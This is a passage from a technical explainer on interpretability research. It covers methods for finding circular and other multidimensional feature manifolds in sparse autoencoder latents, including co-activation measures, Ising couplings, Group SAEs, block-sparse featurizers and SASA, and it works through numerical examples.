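They then checked whether the scores would have found these clusters. For each of the 1,000 clusters, they computed both scores in the planes of components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5, averaged each score over the planes, and ranked the clusters by $S(1 - M_\varepsilon)$. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. For a second ranking, they sorted the clusters by each score separately and gave each one the smaller of its two positions. This put the three at 8th, 12th and 105th. So the scores narrow the search considerably, but the months fall outside the top 20 in both rankings. Averaging over planes probably worsens the rankings of these clusters, because a circle fills just one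 of the four planes.

Spectral clustering was difficult to run on the 65,536 latents for Mistral 7B, so Engels and colleagues used a simpler algorithm. They linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, removed links below 0.5, and took the connected components as clusters. At layer 8 this gave about 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 latents. They inspected roughly 2,000 of these clusters and found the circles of weekdays and months again, but no other clearly irreducible shape. In the Mistral circles, "weekend" also appeared between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

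A threshold that is too low merges nearly all latents into one cluster, and one that is too high leaves each latent in its own cluster. The weekday cluster appeared over a fairly broad range of thresholds in between, and the number of neighbours per latent made little difference.

Engels and colleagues found only five circles in about 2,500 inspected clusters. They give four possible reasons: they may not have understood some high-scoring clusters, most features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or few such features may exist. Their data cannot distinguish between these reasons.

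### Why directions can mislead

The clustering argument depends on the SAE tiling the manifold finely. With the Mistral settings, latents around a circle form one connected component only if neighbours are at most 60 degrees apart, which requires at least six evenly spaced latents. If four latents represent the circle, one for each half-axis, their cosines with each other are 0 or −1, so none of them are linked. Two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions also have a cosine close to 0, so the directions of these latents don't distinguish them from unrelated ones.

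The half-axis case is realistic, since Dalili and Mahdavi's TopK SAEs came close to it on synthetic data. Clustering by direction is therefore least suited to the SAEs that represent manifolds most compactly.

Tiling causes a different problem, because latents that tile the same manifold can have very different directions. Among 32 latents around a circle, two that lie a quarter turn apart are perpendicular, and two on opposite sides have a cosine of −1. A graph can still connect them through the latents in between, but only if the chain has no gaps. Bhalla and colleagues point out that even latents for adjacent regions need not have similar directions if the regions do not overlap. For example, the last-digit and decade latents for years need not point the same way.

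Engels and colleagues expected a large improvement from combining directions with firing patterns. They suggested linking latents by the larger of their cosine and Jaccard similarities. The Jaccard similarity is the number of inputs on which both latents fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.

### Measuring which latents fire together

Most measures of co-activation start from three frequencies: how often latent $a$ fires ($p_a$), how often latent $b$ fires ($p_b$), and how often both fire on the same input ($p_{ab}$).

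- Conditional co-activation, $p_{ab}/p_a$, is the probability that $b$ fires given that $a$ does. It is high for any $b$ that fires on nearly everything.
- Pointwise mutual information (PMI), $\log \frac{p_{ab}}{p_a p_b}$, compares the joint frequency with the one expected by chance. It corrects for common latents but is unreliable for rare ones.
- Pearson correlation compares activation levels. Applied to on-off states, it is called the phi coefficient.
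- Mutual information, often divided by an entropy to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how much the on-off state of one latent reveals about the other.
- An Ising coupling measures how strongly two on-off states depend on each other once all other latents are accounted for.

The differences matter most for latents that exclude each other. The table gives the values for two latents that each fire on 1 percent of tokens. In the last column, they fire together on one token in a million, a hundredth of the chance rate. The Ising values assume no other latents.

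| Measure | Together half the time | Independent | Almost never together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-activation | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.33 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.49 | 0 | −0.01 |
| PMI | 3.9 | 0 | −4.6 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.31 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Ising coupling | 1.3 | 0 | −1.2 |

The phi coefficient is −0.01 for two rare latents that almost totally exclude each other, because both would usually be off anyway. Only PMI and the Ising coupling are large in magnitude for such pairs.

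Exclusion matters because latents that shatter a manifold rarely fire together. If an SAE had one latent for each month, the June and December latents would almost never fire on the same token, even though they belong to the same circle. A search for latents that fire together would put them in separate groups.

Detecting exclusion takes a lot of data. If an SAE has 32,768 latents and 64 are active per token, the average latent fires on about 0.2 percent of tokens. If two such latents fired independently, they would fire together about four times in a million tokens. Seeing no joint firing in a million tokens is therefore only weak evidence of exclusion, and even weaker for rarer latents.

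The choice of input unit also changes what a measure finds. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) counts two latents as co-occurring if both fire within the same block of 256 tokens, and uses the phi coefficient, among other measures, to sort latents into groups it calls lobes. It also clusters the same latents by cosine similarity and compares the two groupings using adjusted mutual information, which corrects for chance matches. Latents that fire in the same blocks tend to point in similar directions, so directions are informative at this coarse scale. But a block of 256 tokens mostly reflects the topic of a text, and a topic can involve many manifolds.

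### Fitting Ising couplings

The Ising model comes from the physics of magnets, and neuroscientists have used it to describe which nerve cells fire together. Bhalla and colleagues apply it to the on-off states of latents. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if latent $i$ is active on a token and $-1$ if it is not. The model assigns a probability to every pattern of states:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big( \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i \Big)$$

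The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if the two latents favour the same state and negative if they favour opposite ones. With only two latents, the coupling is a quarter of the log odds ratio:

$$J_{12} = \frac{1}{4} \log \frac{p_{++}\; p_{--}}{p_{+-}\; p_{-+}}$$

With more latents, the couplings separate direct from indirect dependence. Suppose a latent for share prices and a latent for weekdays both fire often in financial news, and a third fires on financial news in general. The first two are correlated, but the correlation may disappear once the third is taken into account, in which case their coupling is zero. By a classical theorem, $J_{ij} = 0$ in an Ising model if and only if latents $i$ and $j$ are independent given all the others.

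The theorem behind this guarantee requires every on-off pattern to have a nonzero probability, but a TopK SAE never produces a pattern with more than $k$ active latents. The model also can only account for influences that some latent represents, so if no latent tracks financial news, the spurious coupling remains.

The fitting procedure has four parts.

**Pseudo-likelihood.** The exact probability of a pattern requires a sum over all possible patterns, of which there are $2^{32{,}768}$ for an SAE with 32,768 latents. The fit instead maximises the probability of each latent's state given all the others:

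$$p(s_i \mid s_{\text{rest}}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-2 s_i \,(h_i + \sum_{j \ne i} J_{ij} s_j)\big)}$$

This amounts to one logistic regression per latent, with the constraint that $J_{ij} = J_{ji}$. There are still about 537 million couplings, so fitting them takes substantial compute.

**Regularisation.** With so many couplings, some will look large by chance. The fit therefore shrinks the couplings, and the extended Bayesian information criterion (EBIC) sets how much. EBIC balances the fit against the number of nonzero couplings, with a larger penalty per coupling when there are many candidates. With a million tokens and $\gamma = 0.5$, the setting Bhalla and colleagues use, a coupling between two of 32,768 latents would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 12 to be worth including.

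**Communities.** The Louvain algorithm sorts latents into groups with more coupling inside them than each latent's total coupling would predict. It uses the absolute values $|J_{ij}|$, so mutual exclusion counts toward grouping two latents as much as equally strong joint firing does.

**Spectral gap.** For each group, Bhalla and colleagues run PCA on the latents' activation levels and look for a sharp drop in variance after the first few components, which would indicate a low-dimensional shape. This check works better for overlapping latents than for separated ones. If 32 latents each covered a separate arc of a circle, the variance of their activation levels would spread evenly over 31 components, even though the decoded points lie in a plane.

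Using absolute values can also link latents for unrelated subjects, which exclude each other too because few tokens concern, for example, both baking and tax law. Conditioning on the other latents should weaken many of these couplings but may not remove them. A strong negative coupling is therefore a reason to examine two latents together, but deciding whether they cover one manifold requires looking at the shape of the group.

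### The sign pattern of each regime

The signs of the couplings within a group indicate how the SAE represents the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues summarise them with the signed cohesion of a group $G$, which is the average sign over all pairs:

$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}} \sum_{a<b \,\in\, G} \operatorname{sign}(J_{ab})$$

It ranges from −1, when the members of every pair exclude each other, to +1, when the members of every pair fire together. The definitions combine it with the group's size and a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1.

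| Regime | Size of the group | Signed cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the embedding dimension | At least $\tau$ |
| Shattering | Much larger | At most $-\tau$ |
| Dilution | Much larger | Between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ |

In capture, the same latents fire on every point of the manifold, so all couplings are positive. In shattering, each latent fires on a different part of the manifold, so almost all couplings are negative. Dilution produces both positive and negative couplings, because latents for the same region fire together and latents for distant regions do not.

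The boundaries between capture, dilution and shattering depend on $\tau$. For example, if 40 latents are evenly spaced on a circle and six fire at any angle, each latent overlaps with 10 of the other 39. If overlapping pairs have positive couplings and the rest have negative ones, the signed cohesion is about −0.49, which counts as dilution if $\tau$ is 0.5 but shattering if $\tau$ is 0.4. The half-axis version of capture is also ambiguous, because the latents in two of its six pairs are opposite and exclude each other, so its cohesion is at most 0.33.

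A more serious problem is that the method works worst on dilution, the usual case on Llama. Bhalla and colleagues argue that capture and shattering produce clear communities in $|J|$ but dilution does not, which is why they need the spectral-gap check.

### The test of five measures

Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures for grouping latents, using the colour, weekday and temperature manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B. For each manifold, they used labelled prompts to select the three most relevant latents. They then applied each measure to every pair of the nine latents and checked whether the three from each manifold stood out as a block.

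| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Ising couplings | Among the two clearest separations |
| Conditional co-activation | Among the two clearest separations |
| Pointwise mutual information | Not singled out as a success or a failure |
| Pearson correlation of activation levels | Did not recover the blocks |
| Cosine similarity of decoder directions | Did not recover the blocks |

This test covers only nine latents, which form 36 pairs, nine of them with both latents from the same manifold. The comparison also relies on visual inspection of the similarity matrices. A real search has to find such groups among tens of thousands of latents, where a measure that separates these nine may still produce many false matches.

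The test supports grouping latents by their firing patterns rather than their directions, but it gives little reason to prefer Ising couplings to simple conditional co-activation, which did about as well. Conditional co-activation can only succeed if latents of the same manifold fire together, so the selected latents must have overlapped a good deal. The test did not cover mutually exclusive latents, where the Ising model should have its main advantage.

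In a related experiment, Bhalla and colleagues compared three ways of displaying a known group, using three latents for weekdays and three for colours. They plotted the latents' levels as coordinates, plotted the partial reconstruction from those latents, and projected the original activations onto the subspace spanned by the latents' decoder directions. The projection reproduced the continuous shape best. A group can thus be useful even if its latents' levels are poor coordinates, because its directions still identify the right subspace. However, a projection also picks up any other concept that overlaps with this subspace. The partial reconstruction used by Engels and colleagues is meant to exclude such concepts.

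### Searching Llama without labels

Bhalla and colleagues then ran the full Ising procedure, without labels, on a BatchTopK SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The SAE had 32,768 latents and a budget of 64 active latents per token. Temperature, colours and political bias, which they already knew from labelled prompts, each appeared as a separate community with a coherent shape.

The search also returned an unexpected shape. Its latents fire in scientific text, and position on it corresponds to the degree of measurement error and imprecision. A labelled search would have found it only if someone had thought to write prompts about measurement uncertainty. The best argument for post hoc grouping is that it can suggest concepts missing from the researcher's list. The uncertainty manifold is still only a candidate, because the steering experiments covered known concepts such as temperature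 and age.

The search's reliability is hard to judge. Bhalla and colleagues name three recovered manifolds out of the nine concepts they had studied with prompts, and do not report how many communities the search returned or how many of those had no recognisable shape. Their result shows that the method can find manifolds, but not how many it misses or how many groups a researcher would have to look through.

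They call post hoc grouping a workaround because the groups can only be as good as the tiling the SAE happened to learn, and because many latents have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to more than one thing. A latent that fires for a final 7 in years might also fire for a final 7 in prices, and would then belong to two manifolds, but Louvain puts each latent in exactly one community. Clustering latents instead of activations allows an activation to belong to several manifolds, but still assumes that each latent belongs to only one.

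### Groups without a continuous shape

Latents that fire together do not necessarily cover a manifold. Two applications from 2026 use groups of such latents for other purposes, and their results illustrate the kinds of groups that co-activation produces when nobody selects for shape.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, wanted to predict what a language model would learn from a preference dataset, which pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt. Single latents were too narrow for this because an SAE can split one behaviour across many of them. The team computed the normalised mutual information between the on-off states of latents, kept the top 1 percent of pairs, and grouped the latents into 814 clusters with the Leiden algorithm, a relative of Louvain. Mutual information is tiny for rare latents that exclude each other, so the strongest pairs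 will mostly be latents that fire together.

One cluster covers texts about Judaism and Christianity, including scripture, doctrine, worship and religious practice. These subjects belong together but have no natural order, so there is no reason to expect a curve that runs from scripture through doctrine to worship. Still, predictions from the dataset about which clusters would become more or less active after training matched the actual changes with an $R^2$ of 0.9. Grouping can therefore usefully summarise behaviour without recovering any geometry.

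The second case comes from a model that plans a car's path from a camera image, its recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained an SAE with 384 latents on the planner's final internal state. They dropped latents that fired on fewer than 0.5 percent or more than 50 percent of 106,360 scenes, which left 258. They then linked pairs with a phi coefficient of at least 0.35 and took connected components with three or more latents:

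| Latents | Typical scenes |
|---|---|
| 64 | Stopped or slow, going straight |
| 36 | Slow left turn |
| 34 | Fast, going straight |
| 27 | Slow right turn |

Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the route instruction with 98.3 percent accuracy. This is less surprising given that the instruction is one of the model's inputs. The clusters are fairly robust to the choice of algorithm, since a second algorithm that needs no threshold gave 94.3 percent of the latents the same label. But they do depend on the threshold. At 0.20, 238 latents merged into a single cluster, and at 0.40 there were six clusters, two of them with only three latents each.

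Three of the clusters correspond to separate instructions, with no obvious continuum between them. Speed is continuous, but the method divided straight driving into a slow cluster and a fast one. In their most typical scenes, the average speed was about one standard deviation below the mean for the slow cluster and about one above it for the fast cluster. If the planner represents speed as a manifold, the method split that manifold between two clusters. This can happen because the graph contains only positive correlations, so latents at opposite ends of a scale have no direct link and share a cluster only if latents for intermediate values connect them.

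Grouping latents by the absolute value of their Ising couplings might have joined the two speed clusters, but it might also have joined left turns to right turns, which exclude each other just as strictly. A researcher cannot distinguish a scale of speeds from a set of separate manoeuvres by firing patterns alone, and has to decode the group to see whether the points between the extremes are filled in.

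## Training a dictionary whose units are blocks

Post hoc methods use firing patterns to infer which latents belong together. In a structured dictionary, the designer sets the groups before training by dividing the directions into blocks and measuring sparsity block by block. Using several directions in one block then counts little more against sparsity than using one. Statisticians have used such schemes since the 2000s, mostly under the name "group sparsity". An early attempt to build an SAE this way in 2024 gave disappointing results, but several designs from 2026 did much better.

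### The group penalty

The L1 penalty adds up the levels of all latents. The group penalty instead takes the Euclidean length (the L2 norm) of the levels within each block, and adds up these lengths:

$$\Omega(z) = \sum_g \lVert z_g \rVert_2$$

Here $z_g$ is the list of levels in block $g$. Suppose two latents fire at levels 3 and 4. The penalty is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ if they are in the same block and $3 + 4 = 7$ if they are in separate blocks. If every block contains one latent, the group penalty is the same as the L1 penalty.

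Sharing a block reduces the penalty on a second latent by the largest fraction when that latent is only slightly active. If one latent is at level 3, raising another in its block from 0 to 0.1 adds less than 0.002 to the penalty, whereas the same increase in an inactive block adds the full 0.1. The penalty therefore favors using more latents in an active block over activating a new one.

This also changes the L1 argument for tiling. Two perpendicular latents in one block reconstruct the 45-degree point on the unit circle with a penalty of 1, instead of 1.41 under L1, and the penalty is also 1 for every other point on the quarter circle between them. Adding directions in between doesn't lower the penalty as long as the two latents stay perpendicular, which the penalty does not ensure.

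### The Group SAE study

Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann (2025), in *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, describe about three months of work that followed the paper on circular features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They wanted an SAE that would find multidimensional features directly, without clustering afterwards. They didn't publish the results at first, but Engels wrote them up almost a year later because several other researchers were planning to try the same thing.

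Their Group SAE is an ordinary SAE with non-negative levels, except that its latents are divided into blocks of equal size and the group penalty replaces L1. They first tested it on synthetic data with 1,600 circles in a 200-dimensional space. The circles were really ellipses, because the two random unit vectors defining each one were not exactly perpendicular. Each circle had a 1 in 100 chance of being present in a data point, which was therefore the sum of random points from about 16 circles. The superposition was heavy, since the 1,600 planes would need 3,200 dimensions to avoid overlapping.

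For comparison, they trained two ordinary SAEs with 12,800 and 25,600 latents, or 8 and 16 per circle, though four would be enough, one for each half-axis. The SAEs found the planes of the circles with close to the ideal number of active latents, but recovered only about half of the variance. The wider SAE put about twice as many latents in each plane as the narrower one, whereas a good Group SAE was supposed to use four.

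With blocks of two latents, training placed both latents in a block in the plane of the same circle, but they pointed in the same direction. The group penalty is lower for such duplicates. A single latent at level 1 has a penalty of 1, while two identical latents at level 0.5 produce the same output with a penalty of only 0.707. Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann fixed this with an extra loss term, which adds the dot product of each pair of directions in a block if it is positive. The directions in each block then became perpendicular.

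However, several blocks still shared each plane, and this problem was never really solved. The geometry suggests it was partly unavoidable. With non-negative levels, a block of two perpendicular directions reaches only the quarter of the plane between them. Two blocks can supply all four half-axes, but in two of the four quarters both blocks have to fire, and the penalty rises to as much as 1.41 again. The penalty is lowest with at least one block for each quarter, which means eight latents per circle instead of four.

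They also trained Group SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. At the same sparsity, the Group SAEs explained slightly more variance than a ReLU SAE and preserved the model's predictions slightly better, though ReLU SAEs were no longer a strong baseline. In many blocks, the two latents fired on mostly the same inputs. Some blocks had an interpretable plane, but Engels didn't see very interesting geometry in them and thought that clustering an ordinary SAE's latents might have found the same examples.

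The most direct test used the names of months. The researchers took sentences ending in a month's name from a large text collection, picked the 25 latents that responded most, and decoded only those. A circle appeared in the third and fourth principal components for both the ordinary SAE and the Group SAE. The ordinary latents mostly fired on one month each, whereas many of the Group SAE's latents fired on several neighbouring months. About half of the Group SAE's 25 latents shared a block with another of the 25, which would almost never happen by chance. But the circle was still spread over nearly 20 blocks, and both dictionaries needed many latents to span the month and weekday planes.

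A TopK version worked badly. A gated version did not improve explained variance (a gated SAE computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires). The team did not investigate why.

### Latents that cannot change blocks

A designer has to choose the blocks before knowing what the features are. Some features may need more than two directions, many may need only one, and a latent for Tuesday could belong to more than one manifold. Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann also noticed that although the loss is lower when the right latents share a block, nothing in training pushes them into the same block if they start in different ones.

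They showed this with a permutation test. They trained an SAE on synthetic data, shuffled its vectors across the blocks, and continued training. The SAE could not recover the correct blocks.

The reason is probably that a latent cannot jump from one block to another. Suppose the two latents for one circle are in blocks 1 and 7. To bring them together, another latent in block 1 would have to rotate away from its own feature until it pointed along the missing direction. The loss would rise during this rotation, because the latent would stop representing its old feature before it could usefully represent the new one, and gradient descent does not take such a path. The blocks on fresh synthetic data were presumably correct because the latents learned their features in the right blocks from the start. Engels doubted that this would happen as easily with real text.

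The team considered several ways to learn the blocks:

- **Reassignment.** Every so often, sort the latents into new blocks by Jaccard similarity. This would amount to repeating post hoc grouping during training. They never tried it.
- **Runs of neighbours.** Treat any sequence of consecutive latents that fire together as a block, so that block sizes can vary. This was Brinkmann's idea, and Engels recalls that it was not particularly promising.
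- **Gradual neighbourhoods.** Let the discount for firing together fade with the distance between two latents in the list, instead of ending at the edge of a block.
- **A learned map.** Give each latent a position in a space of one or two dimensions, and treat latents that are close together as a block.

Engels tested the learned map without an SAE. Training pulled items from the same set to within a distance of 0.1 and pushed other items at least 1 apart. This worked well when only one pair of items occurred at a time. When each pair occurred independently with a probability of 0.1, which is closer to how real activations behave, true partners still ended up close together, but chance co-occurrences also pulled unrelated pairs together, and the whole map wrapped into a ring.

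Looking back, Engels was not sure that dictionary learning was the right tool, because a model might contain many more manifolds than concepts. In the embedding layer, for example, an SAE with one latent per token reconstructs every embedding perfectly with a single active latent, but the layer may contain many more multidimensional structures than there are tokens. He also found success hard to measure, because two related latents in a block could be a real two-dimensional feature or just two correlated one-dimensional ones.

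### Three block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues took up block sparsity again in June 2026, mainly for vision models. Their three designs, which they call block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), share a linear decoder:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} D_g z_g$$

The dictionary has $G$ blocks, and the $r$ columns of $D_g$ are the directions in block $g$. The entries of $z_g$ can be negative because none of the designs uses a ReLU. In the table, $u_g$ is the block's code before selection.

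| Design | Encoder | Selection | Constraint on the directions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | $u_g = W_g x + c_g$ | Keep the $k$ blocks with the largest $\lVert u_g \rVert_2$ | Squared lengths in a block add up to at most 1 | Reconstruction error |
| Grassmannian | $u_g = \gamma D_g^\top x$ | Same as vanilla | Perpendicular and of length one within a block | Reconstruction error |
| Group lasso | $u_g = W_g x + c_g$ | Shrink every block, and zero those below a learned threshold | None stated | Reconstruction error plus $\lambda \sum_g \lVert z_g \rVert_2$ |

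All three can also use an auxiliary loss, which trains the next $k$ blocks in the ranking to reconstruct the error left by the selected blocks.

**Vanilla.** This is a TopK SAE with blocks in place of latents. Suppose one block has the code $(3, 4)$, another has $(0, 4.5)$, and only one block may be active. Their norms are 5 and 4.5, so the first block keeps both its coordinates. An ordinary TopK SAE that may use two latents would keep the 4.5 and the 4, and drop the first block's 3. Without the limit on the directions' lengths, training could lengthen the directions in some blocks and shrink their codes to match, which would distort the ranking by norm. Fel and colleagues start the encoder as a rescaled transpose of the decoder, which prevents most dead blocks.

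**Grassmannian.** The name is the mathematical term for the set of all flat subspaces of a given dimension. There is no separate encoder. Each block's code is the projection of the activation onto the block's directions, multiplied by a learned number $\gamma$ that all blocks share. $\gamma$ makes up for energy lost because the encoder and decoder are tied. The directions slowly drift from perpendicular during training, so a standard matrix factorisation corrects them every 20 steps.

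**Group lasso.** Here no fixed number of blocks is active. The encoder's output goes through a block soft-threshold:

$$z_g = \max\left(1 - \frac{\theta_g}{\lVert u_g \rVert_2},\ 0\right) u_g$$

With $u_g = (3, 4)$ and a threshold $\theta_g$ of 1, the norm is 5, so block thresholding multiplies both coordinates by $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$ and gives $(2.4, 3.2)$. This reduces the norm to 4 but preserves the ratio of the coordinates, and therefore the angle. Thresholding each coordinate separately would give $(2, 3)$ and turn the point by about three degrees. If the block represents the months as a circle, the angle encodes the month, so turning the point distorts that information. The distortion can be larger near an axis. For example, separate thresholding would change $(0.5, 4)$ to $(0, 3)$ and lose the smaller coordinate, while block thresholding gives about $(0.38, 3.01)$.

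Like L1, the soft-threshold also shrinks everything it keeps. Fel and colleagues control the number of active blocks by applying the group penalty only while that number is above a target, which they describe as a practical device. They don't state a length limit for this decoder, though one seems necessary, as with L1.

All three designs measure how active a block is by its norm alone, so the axes inside the block are arbitrary. Rotating those axes can turn the code $(3, 4)$ into $(5, 0)$ without moving the point in activation space. The L1 norm falls from 7 to 5, but the Euclidean norm stays at 5. A researcher therefore should not interpret a single coordinate as if it were an SAE latent. Fel and colleagues interpret the block's norm as the strength of the concept. To see how the concept varies, they run PCA on the block's contributions over many inputs.

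### Block sparsity as the most probable code

Fel and colleagues also derive block sparsity from a model of how activations arise. They take the additive mixture of manifolds and assume that each manifold lies in a flat subspace of dimension $r$. Each block is on with probability $p$. When it is on, its code is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $R$, and otherwise its code is zero. This is called a spike-and-slab prior, with the spike at zero and the slab spread over the ball. The activation is the sum of the active blocks' contributions plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

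Given an activation, the most probable code is the one that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_g D_g z_g \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\, V\right)$$

where $V$ is the volume of the ball. The proof is short. The Gaussian noise contributes the squared error, divided by $2\sigma^2$. An inactive block contributes $\log(1-p)$ to the log-probability, and an active one contributes $\log(p/V)$ wherever it is in the ball. Switching a block on therefore costs the same amount regardless of its code, and multiplying everything by $\sigma^2$ gives the formula.

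For blocks of two directions with $R = 1$, $V$ is about 3.14. If $p = 0.01$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, then $\lambda$ is about 0.057. A block is worth switching on if it reduces the squared error by more than $2\lambda$, or about 0.115. Rarer concepts and noisier activations raise this threshold. Block sparsity means that once a block is on, changing the coefficients inside it adds no further penalty.

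The result depends on several assumptions:

- The dictionary is already known. The result concerns the best code for a given dictionary, and says nothing about whether training will find the right blocks.
- All blocks have the same dimension, and they switch on independently with the same probability. Months and years, for instance, often appear together in dates.
- The code fills a ball evenly. A circle does not fill its disc, so the prior describes the flat subspace around a manifold and not the manifold itself.

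The slab does not have to be a uniform ball. Fel and colleagues show that a Gaussian slab gives the same penalty per block plus a penalty on squared levels, and that a slab that decays exponentially with the block's norm gives the group penalty. They also note that finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general, so all three featurizers only approximate it.

The value of $\lambda$ is less reliable than the form of the penalty, because the proof compares a probability, $1 - p$, with a density, $p/V$, and a density depends on the units of measurement. In units 100 times as large, the same ball would have a radius of 0.01 and a volume of about 0.0003. The logarithm would then be negative, and the formula would reward active blocks.

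With $r = 1$ the same derivation gives an ordinary count of active directions, so it shows only which penalty fits if concepts are multidimensional, not whether they are. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would poorly suit language and video, whose structure may be hierarchical or unfold over time.

### SASA and the nuclear norm

Dalili and Mahdavi nevertheless built their design for language models. Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders (SASA) compute a signed code $E_g x$ for each block, keep the $s$ blocks with the largest norms (Top-s group gating), and decode them with $D_g$. So far this is nearly the vanilla BSF, apart from details such as the normalisation of the decoder. The main addition is a penalty on each block:

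$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_g \lVert D_g E_g \rVert_*$$

The matrix $D_g E_g$ maps an activation to the block's contribution. Its nuclear norm, $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$, is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. Penalising this norm drives weak singular values to zero, much as an L1 penalty does to weak latents. A block with six directions can then shrink to two if its feature is a circle, which lies in a plane.

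If a block handles one feature with variance $v$ along some direction, and reproduces a fraction $q$ of that direction, the error and penalty add up to $v(1-q)^2 + \lambda q$. This sum is smallest at $q = 1 - \lambda/(2v)$, or at $q = 0$ if $v$ is at most $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the block reproduces 75 percent of a direction with variance 1 and drops one with variance 0.2. The penalty thus adapts the rank but also shrinks the directions the block keeps. It also affects rare concepts differently from common ones, which could matter on real text. The loss averages the error over all tokens but adds the penalty once per block, so a rare concept keeps the same number of directions only if it varies more when it does appear.

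Dalili and Mahdavi prove, in a simple setting, that the penalty favours keeping a feature in one block. They consider a single feature distributed uniformly on a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace. Each input activates one block, which has at least $d$ directions. If $\lambda$ is between zero and $t^2/d$, then at every global minimum of the loss, almost all inputs activate the same block, and that block spans the feature's subspace.

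For example, on a circle of radius $\sqrt{2}$ with $\lambda = 0.5$, the lowest loss with a single block is 0.875. If two blocks each cover the half of the circle closest to their own axis, the lowest loss is about 1.21. The points in each half vary along both directions, so each block must either incur a penalty for the second direction or leave it out. Without the penalty, two blocks that both span the plane would do as well as one.

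The theorem describes the best possible solution, which training may not find, and it covers only one feature at a time. Dalili and Mahdavi leave the case of several superposed features to future work.

On GPT-2 they used 4,096 blocks of six directions, with 20 blocks active per token. On Mistral 7B they used 4,096 blocks of eight directions, with 10 active. They tested the nuclear norm penalty separately, on synthetic features of one to eight dimensions, using blocks of ten directions. They measured each block's effective rank, which is the number of singular values needed to reach 90 percent of the sum of their squares. For one-dimensional features, the penalty lowered the effective rank from 7.1 to 4.2, which is closer to the true dimension but still well above it. For eight-dimensional features, the effective rank fell from 8.1 to 7.9. The explained variance fell from 98.3 to 97.2 percent.

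The penalty also doesn't appear necessary in practice to keep features from being split across many blocks. When Dalili and Mahdavi switched it off in another synthetic experiment, SASA still represented each feature with close to the smallest possible number of blocks.

### Why the later designs did better

All three BSFs recovered most synthetic manifolds in single blocks, and SASA found blocks for calendar concepts in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. These methods differ from the Group SAE in several ways, so it is hard to tell which change improved the results.

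**Signed codes.** Fel and colleagues argue that a ReLU restricts a block to a cone. With non-negative levels, two perpendicular directions cover only a quarter of their plane, and three cover only an eighth of their space. The argument is sound and may explain why the Group SAE put several blocks in each plane. It applies most strongly to shapes centred on the origin, like the synthetic circles, but the circles in GPT-2 are cross-sections of cones. Three perpendicular directions with non-negative levels can hold a round cone if its sides are within about 35 degrees of its axis. A ReLU might therefore limit a block less on GPT-2's month circle than on the synthetic circles.

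The experimental evidence is limited. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun say that removing the ReLU mattered across all their variants, but they give no figures. They also repaired SMixAE, another recent featurizer with multidimensional units, and its average recovery of synthetic shapes rose from 0.71 to 0.85. But the repair introduced both signed codes and a new rule for selecting blocks, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

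**Selection of whole blocks.** In the Group SAE, the penalty acted on blocks but the ReLU acted on single latents, so one latent in a block could be on while the other was off. The 2026 designs switch the whole block on or off. Fixing the number of active blocks does not seem necessary, because the group lasso featurizer doesn't do so and performed about as well as the other two designs on synthetic data. We don't yet know whether whole-block selection would help without signed codes, because all of the 2026 designs have both. The failed TopK Group SAE doesn't settle this either, because Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann do not describe how it chose its latents.

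Only the Grassmannian featurizer requires the directions in each block to be orthonormal, meaning perpendicular and of length one. The vanilla and group lasso versions recovered the synthetic shapes about as well without this constraint. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, compared all three on photographs and chose the vanilla version for their own method because it did best in their first test. Orthonormal blocks may still be useful, but they don't explain why the newer designs work. The Group SAE needed something to keep its directions apart because its penalty rewarded duplicates. The two designs that keep only the top $k$ blocks don't penalize the size of the codes, so duplicates have no such advantage.

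**Wider blocks.** The Group SAE experiments used blocks of two, while the 2026 designs mostly used three or more. A circle of months that also varies in strength needs more than two directions, even with signed codes. Dalili and Mahdavi tested SASA with different block widths on GPT-2, holding the number of active directions fixed. They measured absorption, which occurs when the main units for a concept are weak or inactive and other units represent it instead. Averaged over ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and colours, absorption was 23.9 percent with blocks of six, 43.4 percent with blocks of two, and 46.4 percent for the best ordinary SAE. On this measure, SASA lost most of its advantage with blocks of two, although it still had signed codes and selected whole blocks.

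The newer designs were also tested on easier synthetic data. The 1,600 circles needed 16 times as many dimensions as the space had, and about 16 of them were active at once. Fel and colleagues used 128 shapes in 128 dimensions, with four active at once, and these needed just under twice as many dimensions as the space had. Some of the improvement could come from the easier problem, and training the newer designs on the 1,600 circles would be an easy way to find out.

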